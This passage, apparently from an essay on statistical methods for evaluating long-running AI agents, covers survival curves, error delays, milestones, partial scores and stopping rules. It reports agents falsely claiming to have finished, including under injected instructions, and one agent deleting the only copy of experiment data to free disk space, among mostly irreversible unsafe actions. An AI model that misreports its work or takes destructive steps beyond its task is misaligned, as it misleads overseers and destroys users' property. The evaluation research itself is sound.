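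Graham and colleagues propose that the evaluator specify how the value of a solution falls with time, from 1 for an immediate answer to 0 at the limit, and score each agent by its average value. They prove that any ranking which meets six conditions, such as preferring faster solutions, amounts to an average of this kind. If a solution keeps its full value until the deadline, the score is the success rate within the deadline. If its value falls in a straight line to zero at τ, the score is 1 minus the restricted mean divided by τ. The evaluator still has to choose how value falls with time, but can justify that choice by what the user needs.

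### What researchers have done with agents so far

Survival analysis of how long agents take to complete tasks is still rare. Maor Lotan and colleagues count interactions, and the closest other example concerns robots. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) had four AI models use a robot arm to move objects from one bin to another, and recorded the time to each successful placement. Time-outs are treated as unobserved after the test ended. Unrecoverable failures, such as an object lost outside the bins, are given an infinite completion time, so they stay in the denominator and never add to the success rate.

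This shortcut gives the right answer when the evaluator has watched every run for the same length of time. For B's complete data it gives 70%. For the live batch it gives about 66%, because the three young runs that failed stay in the count for all 12 hours, while the 45 unfinished young runs leave the count after two hours. The Aalen-Johansen estimator doesn't have this problem.

Arkhangelskiy's results also show that the ranking of models depends on the choice of summary. Over a horizon of 240 seconds, the restricted mean was about 77 seconds for the model GR00T, 78 for OpenPI, 101 for ACT and 166 for SmolVLA, compared with 10.5 for a person controlling the same arm. ACT came third by this measure, but first when Arkhangelskiy calculated how often each model would beat the human's time, because it had more very fast successes. The operator could intervene only by triggering a safety stop,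 which happened in 18.6% of SmolVLA's episodes and 2.0% of ACT's. Arkhangelskiy reports this rate in a separate column.

The largest application to language-model agents, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), adapted a psychological experiment in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waited or claimed the smaller reward, which ended the run. The analysis treated this early claim, rather than task completion, as the event. It occurred in 14,025 of 84,540 runs across eight models. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) analyses the same event with similar methods.

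Bogdanov and colleagues drew Kaplan-Meier curves and fitted a discrete-time hazard model. If *h* is the probability that an agent claims at step *t* after waiting until then, the model is

log(*h*/(1 − *h*)) = α_*t* + *x*β,

where α_*t* is a separate baseline for each step, *x* describes the conditions of the run and β measures their effects. Telling an agent to act as a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of claiming at any given step by 8.65. Requiring it to question itself before deciding multiplied them by 1.10. The curves also revealed differences in timing that a final success rate would hide. Some models gave in mostly at the start, while others had a second wave of claims late in the run.

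The study shows that evaluators can fit these models to agent data on a large scale, but they weren't needed to handle unfinished runs. Every valid run either ended in a claim or reached step 20, so a Kaplan-Meier curve is the same as a simple count of the agents still waiting. A claim was also the only way to end a run early, so there was no competing outcome.

Other researchers have applied hazards to METR's time horizons, which measure time by how long a human needs for the task. Some concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the horizon curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk within each task is constant.

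A success-by-time curve can make an agent seem to get worse as runs go on, even when its chances on each task have not changed. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance per hour of finishing any easy task and a 10% chance per hour of finishing any hard one, and half the tasks in the batch are easy. In the first hour, 30% of the runs finish. In the second hour, 24% of the remaining runs finish, and in the third, 19%. The rate falls because hard tasks make up a growing share of the runs that are left.

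Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. If the risk of failure per minute is constant within a task, two runs of a 30-minute task face the same total risk as one run of a 60-minute task, so the chance that both runs succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the risk rises during a task, the matching tasks are less than twice as long. Zhao found this pattern for five frontier models in METR's earlier data, which is evidence against a falling risk. In the later data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The comparison also requires assumptions that Zhao says can't be verified from the data, including that a long task behaves like a short one continued for more minutes.

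## How long after a mistake does the failure show?

A survival curve shows when runs end, but the mistake that spoils a run may have happened much earlier. The error delay is the time or number of steps between a mistake and its first visible sign. When the delay is long, a run that looks sound at an early check may already be spoiled. A run can also pass its grader with a fault that shows only when people use the work.

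### How a mistake stays hidden

Agents that work in files and applications make lasting changes that later steps build on. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in agents that operate a desktop computer. In one task, an agent had to order trophies for an office awards ceremony. The source document listed ten award categories, but the agent, EvoCUA-32B, counted nine, entered that as the quantity and placed the order.

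From then on, the order contained the wrong number, and anything based on the order would match that number. An agent could find the mistake only by going back to the original document. This becomes less likely as the run goes on, because a model can read only part of its history. Hu and colleagues let each agent see its 20 most recent screenshots. After 20 more steps, the agent can no longer see the screenshot of the ten categories, but the order for nine trophies remains.

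In another task, the agent had to create five events in a shared web calendar and invite people to them. It opened the computer's local calendar instead. All five events appeared on the screen, but nobody received an invitation.

Automatic checks can miss the same mistakes. Hu and colleagues had a language model write a final check for each of 135 office tasks, but 76 of these checks referred only to values the run itself had produced, so a run could pass them with consistent wrong answers. The researchers therefore tied the checks to known correct values. They then deliberately entered wrong values into longer workflows 17,857 times. About 26% of the wrong values set off a check at a later stage. Another 40% showed up only in the final check or when the final results were compared with the correct ones, and 33% went undetected. Some of the undetected values may have been harmless because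 nothing later depended on them.

Catching wrong values depended mostly on the comparison with correct values. Of 417 candidate workflows, 327 caught at least half of the wrong values with the comparison and 3 did without it.

### A median delay of 17 steps

To measure the delay, researchers need to know when the mistake happened. Hu and colleagues chained office tasks into workflows, so that an agent needed the result of one task to do the next. They ran a reference solution for each workflow and stored the correct value at every step. When an agent failed, they could compare its run with the reference and look for where the two diverged. Human annotators then checked the result.

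In the study, the root cause is the earliest action that the agent never undid and before which it could still have completed the task. The delay is the number of steps from that action to the first step where the error is explicit in the record. Six agents produced 619 failed runs on the 100 test tasks. In one, a user asked for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a salad chain. The agent, Kimi-K3, failed to open the order history at step 3 and carried on without it. The error became explicit at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished, so the delay was 40 steps.

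Errors surfaced a median of 17 steps after their root cause, and 78.1% took three or more steps to surface. Planning and perception mistakes, such as choosing a record from the wrong year, accounted for 57.3% of root causes. Execution mistakes, such as clicking in the wrong place, accounted for 19.1% and usually showed in the next screenshot.

If errors surfaced at a constant rate, the share still hidden would halve every 17 steps, and the share with a delay of at least *d* steps would be

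2^(−*d*/17).

For three steps this gives 88%, ten points more than Hu and colleagues found. Their second experiment allows the same comparison at longer delays. They restarted failed runs at fixed distances from the root cause, but only where the error had not yet surfaced, so the number of restarts at each distance is a rough count of the errors still hidden. The true numbers could be slightly higher, because they also dropped any restart that did not reproduce the original state.

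| Delay of at least | Observed share of errors | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 78% | 88% |
| 5 steps | 74% | 82% |
| 10 steps | 62% | 67% |
| 15 steps | 54% | 54% |
| 20 steps | 45% | 44% |
| 25 steps | 38% | 36% |

The constant rate fits poorly mainly in the first five steps, when about 26% of the errors surface. In each later block of five steps, between 12% and 17% of the remaining errors surface, which is close to constant. This pattern would result from a mixture of slips that show almost at once and wrong decisions that can surface at any time.

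### Delays that nobody observed

Error delays, like run lengths, can be right-censored. In 17 of the 619 failures, the run ended before the error surfaced. Hu and colleagues appear to have left these cases out, because their figure of 78.1% matches 470 of the remaining 602 failures, and no whole number of cases out of 619 rounds to it.

Leaving them out hardly affects the median. About 11 errors surface at each step around it, so adding 17 longer delays would move it by about one step at most.

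A bigger problem is that in 361 of the 602 cases, the evidence first appeared at the last step of the run, often because the agent delivered a wrong result or claimed to have finished. Only 241 of the 619 errors, or 39%, surfaced before the last step. Some of the last-step cases involve no hidden error, since an agent that stops too early makes its mistake at the end. But premature stops and exhausted budgets together account for 23.5% of root causes, or about 145 failures, so more than 200 last-step cases must have another cause.

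In those cases, the delay ended only because the run did, and many of the mistakes might have stayed hidden for longer in a job twice as long. The 17-step median fairly describes how long errors lasted in these runs, but it probably underestimates how long they would last in longer runs.

It also describes mostly weaker agents. Three open models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, EvoCUA-32B and OpenCUA-72B, supplied 83% of the restart points, while GPT 5.5 supplied 3%. The same number of steps can take very different amounts of time. At the speeds Hu and colleagues measured after the restarts, 17 steps take GPT 5.5 about 3 minutes and Claude Opus 4.8 about 20 minutes.

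Finally, measuring the delay requires people to judge where a mistake began and when it became explicit. The published figures for agreement between annotators cover only whether a run completed its task, which is much easier to judge.

### How often agents notice their own mistakes

In the second experiment, each agent resumed one of its own failed runs 0 to 25 steps after the root cause. It received the run's history as if it had just done the work, with no warning that anything was wrong, and could take up to 100 more steps. A language model then judged whether the agent's first few passages of reasoning expressed any doubt about the earlier work.

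The agents usually didn't recognise that something had gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate in the experiment, recognising a problem in 44.0% of cases when it took over the task five steps after the mistake. The other agents stayed below 33% no matter how many steps after the mistake they took over. Kimi-K3 recognised between 7.8% and 18.5% of its errors, although it could solve 66.9% of the original office tasks from a clean start within three tries.

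Noticing an error didn't help much. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent recognised a problem and 12.2% when it did not. Agents often noted an error but left the wrong data in place or repaired only some of the consequences.

Hu and colleagues suggest that errors become easier to notice but harder to repair over time, because more signs of an error appear as it spreads, while the screenshot that would explain it disappears from view. When restarted 25 steps after the mistake rather than 20, GPT 5.5 recognised more problems (21.0%, up from 16.2%) but completed fewer tasks (18.9%, down from 25.5%). The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. GPT 5.5 had only 69 restart points across all six distances, so one or two cases could produce these changes. The cases also differ between distances, because the later restarts could include only errors that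 were still hidden.

Fine-tuning the small Qwen model on about 8,600 examples of successful repairs raised the average share of inherited errors it recognised from 19.9% to 35.2%. It still completed only 1.9% of the tasks.

### Mistakes that lead to other mistakes

A long run may contain dozens of mistakes, and many of them follow from one earlier fault. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs on programming, command-line and biology tasks. People labelled the steps as correct or incorrect, based on what the agent could have known at the time, and marked the first mistake in each run. A language model then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the programming and command-line tasks into root faults, which were new, and consequences of earlier faults.

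The share of mistakes that were root faults, meaning those that started the trouble, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Rejected commands and repeated actions were very common, but they were mostly consequences of other faults. Root faults were more often false beliefs or wrong assumptions about the available tools. Someone who looks only at the visible errors late in a run would therefore often see consequences rather than causes. Two model judges agreed only moderately on which mistakes were root faults, so the exact percentages are less certain than the decline.

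Mistakes also came in clusters:

| Tasks | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Command line | 5.3% | 58.1% |

At the rates in the table, these clusters of wrong steps last 1.7 steps on average in programming and 2.4 in command-line work. The agent then goes back to taking steps that look reasonable when judged one at a time, even if it is still working from a false value.

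Rahman and colleagues call a failed run silent when its last step is correct in itself. Of the failed programming and command-line runs, 84.1% ended silently. That is not far from what one would expect, because most steps in any run are correct. At the rates in the table, about nine in ten steps would be correct over a long run, so the last step of a failed run is only slightly more likely to reveal a problem than a step picked at random. Evaluators still have good reason not to rely on how a run ends.

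Whether a mistake shows also depends on what the agent is working with. The programming agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message often exposed the fault. In command-line tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues describe these recovery figures as directional because they come from smaller samples.

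In about 43% of the failed runs, the annotators found no decisive mistake, and the run went wrong gradually through several weak decisions. A median delay leaves out such failures because they have no single starting point to measure from.

Measuring delays automatically is also difficult. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a failed run, the best result was 26.8% on programming tasks and 32.3% on command-line tasks. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in about half of the programming runs. An error of three steps matters little when the delay is 40 steps, but it would make measurements of short delays unreliable.

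### Why longer tasks fail more often

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks in a controlled way to see where agents break down. They measured a task's length by the smallest number of actions that would complete it. For example, buying a pair of headphones under a price limit takes at least eight actions, however many the agent uses. This measure distinguishes a long task from a short one on which the agent takes unnecessary actions. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks into one.

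They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks grew longer, planning and memory failures made up most of the total. An agent might forget a condition from the instructions or carry out steps in an unworkable order. The task length at which agents failed varied greatly between settings. A simulated robot could move one block reliably but fail completely at three moves in a row, while web agents coped with a similar number of steps.

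Wang and colleagues used a language model to assign the causes of failure and checked its judgments against people's on 40 runs. The people agreed with the model more closely than with one another. The study shows which kinds of mistakes become more common in longer tasks, but it doesn't measure how long each mistake goes unnoticed.

### The half-life of an agent

The simplest account of why agents fail on long tasks is that they face the same risk of failure in every minute of work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data on 170 tasks. If *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *T*₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of success is

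*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀).

*T*₅₀ is then the agent's half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*:

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5).

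For 80% success, the horizon is 0.322 times the half-life, and for 99% it is about one seventieth.

Ord explains this by describing a long task as a chain of smaller ones, where failing any of them means failing the whole task. If an agent has a 50% chance of doing Monday's work correctly and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days right. This assumes that agents rarely recover from a mistake. The restarted desktop runs support that assumption, but the programming runs studied by Rahman and colleagues often succeeded after a mistake.

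The curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.322, given how noisy the data were. He compared the fits by eye and left a formal test to others.

People succeeded on long tasks more often than a constant risk of failure would predict. They completed about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant risk would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20%. They may be better at correcting their mistakes. But the data also mixed people of different ability, which can make the risk appear to fall even if it is constant for each person.

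Nine months later, Ord changed his mind. The analyst Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, known as the Weibull distribution:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*).

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When *k* is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, found it convincing that *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. The values clustered around 0.6 for agents and were about 0.37 for people. The following success rates all assume a 50% horizon of one hour:

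| Length of task for a person | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

With a lower *k*, an agent does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. The choice of curve matters most at high reliability levels. In this example, the 99% horizon is about 52 seconds if the risk is constant and about 3 seconds if *k* is 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows these horizons with any confidence.

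The falling risk may not be real either. Zhao showed that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote to his first paper.

Recording what happens at each step of the same task gives more direct evidence. In the waiting experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues, some models gave in early or in two waves, while GPT-4o-mini's risk of giving in stayed low and nearly flat. If agents differ this much on a toy task, it seems unlikely that one risk curve fits all agents and all kinds of work.

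### Making mistakes and seeing them

Ord's model uses only the final results of tasks, so its half-life describes how often agents fail, but not how long after a mistake anyone could have noticed it (the error delay). Two agents with the same half-life can therefore look very different when checked during a run.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, and each mistake shows 17 steps later. After 50 steps, about 40% of its runs contain a fatal mistake (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Only mistakes from the first 33 steps are visible by then, so 28% of the runs show a problem. Of the 72% that look sound, about one in six already contains a fatal mistake.

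If every mistake showed after 3 steps instead, only 3% of the runs that looked sound at step 50 would already have failed. The agent's eventual success rate would be the same, unless somebody used the earlier warning to rescue a run.

This delay also affects the survival methods. If an evaluator dates each failure by its first visible sign, the curve shows the rate at which failures become visible. When the delay is long, the risk of failure will seem low early in the run even if the agent is making mistakes from the first step.

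### After the agent says it is done

The follow-up period starts when an agent says it has finished, but that claim may be false, and a user who trusts it may rely on incomplete work. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models in simulated applications, with and without hazards such as faults and injected instructions. Agents falsely claimed success in 27.4% of runs without hazards and 61.4% of runs that combined them. The share of runs with unintended damage rose from 1.5% to 20.0%.

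Even when the agent's claim agrees with the tests, a person may find faults that the tests missed. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 reported an early comparison of test results and human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes and judged that none was fit to merge into the project as it stood.

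Only 4 of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one didn't do its main job properly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes per change to repair the four that passed, and 42 minutes per change to repair all 15. The original human work had taken 1.3 hours on average. Four cases are too few to establish a rate. Even if half of all passing changes were fit to merge, a sample of four would include no mergeable changes about 6% of the time.

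METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a larger comparison, did find that about half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests would not have been merged. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 changes by five models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by people that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the agents' results by 68% to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing, and the estimate of about half includes this adjustment. The tests seldom rejected good changes. Maintainers looked at rejected changes for 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected change in only one task.

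The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. These faults take different amounts of time to show. A change that breaks other code may cause a failure as soon as someone uses the affected function. Awkward code can work for years and slow people down only when they have to modify it.

METR's reviewers found these faults by inspecting the finished work, and nobody put the changes into use. The results therefore show how many problems remain after the tests pass, but not how long each would take to appear. METR also notes that the agents had one attempt and could not respond to criticism, as human developers usually can. The newest model compared was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

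Some damage falls outside what the grader checks. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The build succeeded and the grader marked the task as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of the data from an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. Nobody would discover the loss until they looked for the data.

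Their audit found 65 unsafe actions in the 2,518 runs. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. A search for suspicious keywords missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so reading the full run is the only reliable way to find them before the owner does.

Late faults can change a comparison between agents. Agents A and B from the running example end with 50 and 70 passes. Suppose 6 of A's passes and 20 of B's contain a fault that the grader missed, and half of these faults surface in the first week of use:

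| Time of count | A | B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agents finish | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| After one week of use | 47 | 60 | 13 |
| After every fault has surfaced | 44 | 50 | 6 |

The passes that still look good after a week are right-censored as well. Checking both agents' work on the same date can also bias the comparison, because if one agent delivers several days later, its work has had less time to show its faults. Although an early check of unfinished runs can favour the faster agent, an early check of finished work can favour the slower one unless the evaluator starts a separate follow-up clock for each delivery.

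## Can milestones or early signs stand in for the final result?

A run can take most of a day to end, and its hidden faults can take weeks to appear, so evaluators look for something they can measure sooner. One option is a milestone, which is an intermediate result such as a program that compiles. Milestones help evaluators track a run's progress but can mislead them about the final result, because one agent can reach more milestones than another and still complete fewer tasks.

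### What a substitute has to predict

Medical researchers have the same difficulty, because a trial that measures deaths can last for years. They often use a surrogate endpoint instead, a measure that changes earlier, such as blood pressure. In the late 1980s, a trial tested drugs against irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors. Doctors knew that patients with these heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs suppressed the heartbeats, but more patients died on them than on a placebo.

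In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a good surrogate must predict the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it. Once doctors know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction of the outcome.

For agents, let *M* stand for whether a run has reached the milestone. The criterion is then

P(pass | *M*, agent) = P(pass | *M*).

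Suppose that the runs of agents A and B are programming jobs, and the evaluator checks after two hours whether the program compiles:

| Agent | Runs that compile at 2 hours | Of these, eventually pass | Runs that do not compile | Of these, eventually pass | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 45 (75%) | 40 | 5 (13%) | 50 |
| B | 40 | 36 (90%) | 60 | 34 (57%) | 70 |

For both agents, a run that compiles at two hours is much more likely to pass than one that doesn't. The milestone still ranks the agents wrongly, because A leads by 20 points on compiling at two hours but finishes 20 points behind on passing. This could happen if B begins by reorganising the whole program, which breaks it for several hours, while A keeps it working and changes less.

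The criterion fails here because a run of B's that doesn't compile has a 57% chance of passing, compared with 13% for A. If it held, the gap in final results would be

(gap in milestone rate) × (pass rate with the milestone − pass rate without it).

Across both agents, the pass rate is 81% for runs that compile and 39% for runs that don't. An evaluator using these averages would predict that A leads by 0.20 × 0.42, or about 8 points.

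An evaluator can check the criterion only with final results for both agents, and by then the milestone is no longer needed. A milestone saves time only if the evaluator can apply evidence from earlier agents to new ones. Medical statisticians therefore often check across many trials whether treatments that did better on the surrogate also did better on the outcome. Public leaderboards allow a similar check when they publish both milestone and final scores.

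### The gap between partial and full scores

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on 108 long tasks in desktop and web applications. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task. Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints. An agent completes a task in full only if it passes every checkpoint, and its partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes.

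When Hu and colleagues checked the leaderboards in September 2026, the best agent on OSWorld 2.0 had a partial score of 77.7% but completed 44.3% of tasks in full. On Agents' Last Exam, the figures were 59.3% and 34.2%.

Leaderboards from Snorkel AI, a data company that supports both benchmarks, confirm these numbers. Its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists the numbers for Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting, and its *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard lists those for GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness. Claude Opus 5.5 later overtook Astra on that benchmark, with 63.2% and 38.2%, and Snorkel AI now also has a newer version of it, with 122 tasks.

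The 44.3% full-completion rate is uncertain. A second entry for Opus 5 at the same effort setting has a full-completion rate of 31.4% and a partial score of 68.3%. The top entry's exact figure, 44.33%, doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 108, but it does match 43 out of 97. Unless the entry averages several runs, it may leave out 11 tasks. If the agent had failed all 11, its full-completion rate would be 39.8%.

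Hu and colleagues conclude from the gap that agents finish most of a task but fail on a few steps. A completed task contributes 100% to the partial score, so the average score on the remaining tasks is

(partial score − full completion) / (1 − full completion).

This gives 60% for the best agent on OSWorld 2.0, which fits their description, though an average of 60% could also hide some tasks at 90% and others near zero. On Agents' Last Exam, it gives only 38%, and GPT-6 Astra's results vary greatly by level:

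| Level | Passed in full | Mean score | Mean score on tasks not passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (easiest) | 52.2% | 82.3% | 63% |
| Full-Spectrum (middle) | 30.9% | 51.8% | 30% |
| Last-Exam (hardest) | 10.5% | 27.4% | 19% |

Part of the drop may come from graders that set the score to zero when a basic requirement isn't met. Even so, the scores on the hardest tasks are little evidence that the agent usually fails just before the end.

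Agents with the same completion rate can have very different partial scores. An agent with an independent 97% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete 44% of tasks and have a partial score of 97%. The best agent's partial score is only 78%, so its missed checkpoints must be concentrated in certain tasks.

### Does a lead in partial score mean a lead in completed tasks?

The main OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, which allows 500 steps per task, has 24 entries, which form 275 pairs that differ in full completion. In 262 of these pairs (95%), the entry that completed more tasks also had the higher partial score. But most pairs differ by more than five percentage points in full completion. Only 3 of those 218 pairs are in the opposite order by partial score, compared with 10 of the 57 closer pairs. Partial credit is therefore a good guide to large differences in full completion but a weaker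 guide to small ones, which people argue about most often.

Some of these reversals involve a single model. When Claude Opus 5's effort setting was raised from "high" to "xhigh", its partial score rose from 68.9% to 73.1%, but its full completion fell from 36.9% to 33.3%. That fall is only about four tasks, and in a second pair of entries for the same two settings, both scores rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 33.9% on checkpoints at medium effort and 41.5% at maximum effort, but completed one fewer task at maximum. Gaps this small could easily be due to chance, so they don't establish that extra effort raises checkpoint scores while reducing the number of completed tasks.

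Snorkel AI also publishes results for shorter step limits:

| Step limit | GPT-5.5, full | GPT-5.5, partial | Claude Opus 4.7, full | Claude Opus 4.7, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 13.0% | 46.7% | 4.6% | 20.3% |
| 300 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 13.0% | 39.8% |
| 500 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 13.9% | 49.1% |

GPT-5.5 led the other model by 26 points in partial score at 150 steps, but the two were level at 500. GPT-5.5 could send several actions in one batch, which probably let it do more in each step, so part of its early lead may reflect how the benchmark counts steps.

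Between 300 and 500 steps, Opus 4.7 gained more than nine points in partial score but completed only one more task. The rise in partial score was therefore a poor guide to how many completed tasks those 200 steps would add.

### When full success is rare

Partial credit is most useful on tasks that agents almost never complete. On the hardest level of Agents' Last Exam, 21 of the 45 entries passed none of the 38 tasks, and another nine passed one. The pass rate can't rank the 21 entries at zero, but their mean scores range from 0.9% to 10.9%. An agent able to pass 5% of such tasks would have a 14% chance of passing none of the 38 (0.95³⁸), so an agent that scores zero may still be able to pass some.

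The software company Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score in *OSWorld 2.0*, its version of the leaderboard, arguing that this separates them far better than full completion. Epoch AI charts full completion from the same public results and includes the partial score alongside. Both choices are defensible because they suit different readers. Partial scores help researchers see whether a new model has improved, since they can rise before the model completes a whole task. Full completion is more useful to a company deciding whether to hand over a job, because it measures how often the whole job is done correctly.

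A partial score measures how many checkpoints a piece of work satisfies, weighted as the benchmark's designers chose. It doesn't measure how much work remains. An agent that scores 90% on a financial model might need five minutes of help, or it might have built the model on a wrong assumption that forces someone to start again. The repair times that METR's reviewers estimated for code changes measure the remaining work more directly, but they take far more human labour to obtain.

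When no run succeeds, nobody can check whether higher partial scores lead to more completed tasks. Even when a few runs succeed, partial scores and completed tasks can rank models differently. On the hardest level of Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 5 passed one more task than GPT-6 Astra but had a lower mean score, 19.7% compared with 27.4%.

### Stopping runs that look hopeless

Evaluators can also use early signs to decide whether to continue an individual run. This is separate from stopping a whole batch after an interim look. For example, a harness might stop any run that has repeated the same command 20 times.

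The argument for relying on milestones or early signs is that failed attempts can use most of the tokens. Zhou and colleagues ran Gemma on 587 difficult exam questions in the OpenClaw harness, and 89.8% of the output tokens went to attempts that didn't produce a correct answer. But these were short-answer questions rather than long jobs, and most attempts at them fail. Gemma got 164 (28%) right when answering directly. If it had done equally well in OpenClaw, 72% of its attempts would have failed, and those failures would have used 72% of the tokens even if they were the same average length as the successes.

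Stopping attempts at the first bad sign could not have saved the whole 89.8% either, because it saves almost nothing when an attempt looks normal until its last few lines.

Agent B shows what a crude rule can cost. Suppose the evaluator stops everything that is still unfinished after a fixed time, and that runs end at an even rate within each interval of the earlier tables:

| Rule | Running time for 100 runs | Passes | Hours per pass |
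|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 2 hours | 175 hours | 20 | 8.8 |
| Stop at 4 hours | 295 hours | 45 | 6.6 |
| Let every run end | 475 hours | 70 | 6.8 |

Stopping at four hours ends 45 runs, 25 of which would have passed. It saves 38% of the running time but loses 36% of the passes, so the running time per pass stays almost the same. Stopping at two hours increases the running time per pass.

Zhou and colleagues make the same calculation with tokens. On the exam questions, the harness OpenCode used 0.6% fewer output tokens per attempt than Gemma answering directly, but it gave 140 correct answers instead of 164, so it used 16.5% more output tokens per correct answer. Using fewer tokens per attempt reduces the tokens used per correct answer only if the percentage of tokens saved is larger than the percentage of correct answers lost.

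A company with an endless supply of similar tasks might accept the four-hour rule, since it could use the saved time for new ones. The rule would be a poor choice for someone who needs these particular tasks done. The 45 unfinished runs need another 180 hours in total and produce 25 passes, so continuing is worthwhile if a pass is worth more than 7.2 hours of running time.

### How good does a warning sign have to be?

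A better rule would stop only the runs that are going to fail. To judge such a rule, an evaluator needs its detection rate, which is the share of future failures it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of future passes it flags. Overall accuracy isn't enough. Suppose that a rule flags 80% of future failures and 20% of future passes:

| Future passes among 100 unfinished runs | Future failures flagged | Future passes flagged | Flagged runs that would have passed |
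|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 90 | 8 | 18 | 69% |

The rule is correct for 80% of runs in every row. Almost every run it stops is a failure when the agent is weak (top row), but most of the runs it stops would have passed when the agent is strong (bottom row). A rule that works well for one model can become harmful when the evaluator switches to a better one, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. In the top row, a rule that always predicted failure would be 90% accurate, but it would stop every run that would have succeeded.

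Many plausible warning signs also appear in successful runs. Zhou and colleagues found similar shares of tool use and similar strings of repeated checks in correct and incorrect attempts. They also looked at entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens and can seem to indicate confidence. Entropy often fell after a tool returned a result, whether the final answer was right or wrong, and some long, failed attempts had low entropy throughout.

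Repetition is another possible early sign of failure. On the exam questions, a model that labelled errors found repetitive cycles in 36.8% of OpenCode's wrong attempts and 39.4% of ZeroClaw's. But it found that 13.0% of OpenCode's wrong attempts had exhausted their budget, compared with none of ZeroClaw's, so agents that repeat themselves about equally often don't necessarily run out of budget equally often. Because these percentages cover only wrong attempts, an evaluator who wants a false-alarm rate also has to count how often successful attempts contain repetitive cycles.

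A single run can make a sign look much stronger than it is. In one group of 75 failed attempts, tool use made up 61.0% of all steps, but all of it came from one very long attempt. When Zhou and colleagues calculated the share for each attempt and then averaged, the result was 1.3%. The 61.0% figure alone might suggest that heavy tool use leads to failure.

Asking the agent whether something has gone wrong isn't a reliable alternative. In the desktop experiment by Hu and colleagues, no agent recognised more than 44% of its own earlier mistakes. Every restarted run contained a mistake, so the experiment didn't measure how often agents raise false alarms about sound work. Errors can also stay hidden for many steps, and a rule based on the first part of a run can't be used to detect errors that show no sign until later.

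### Testing a stopping rule

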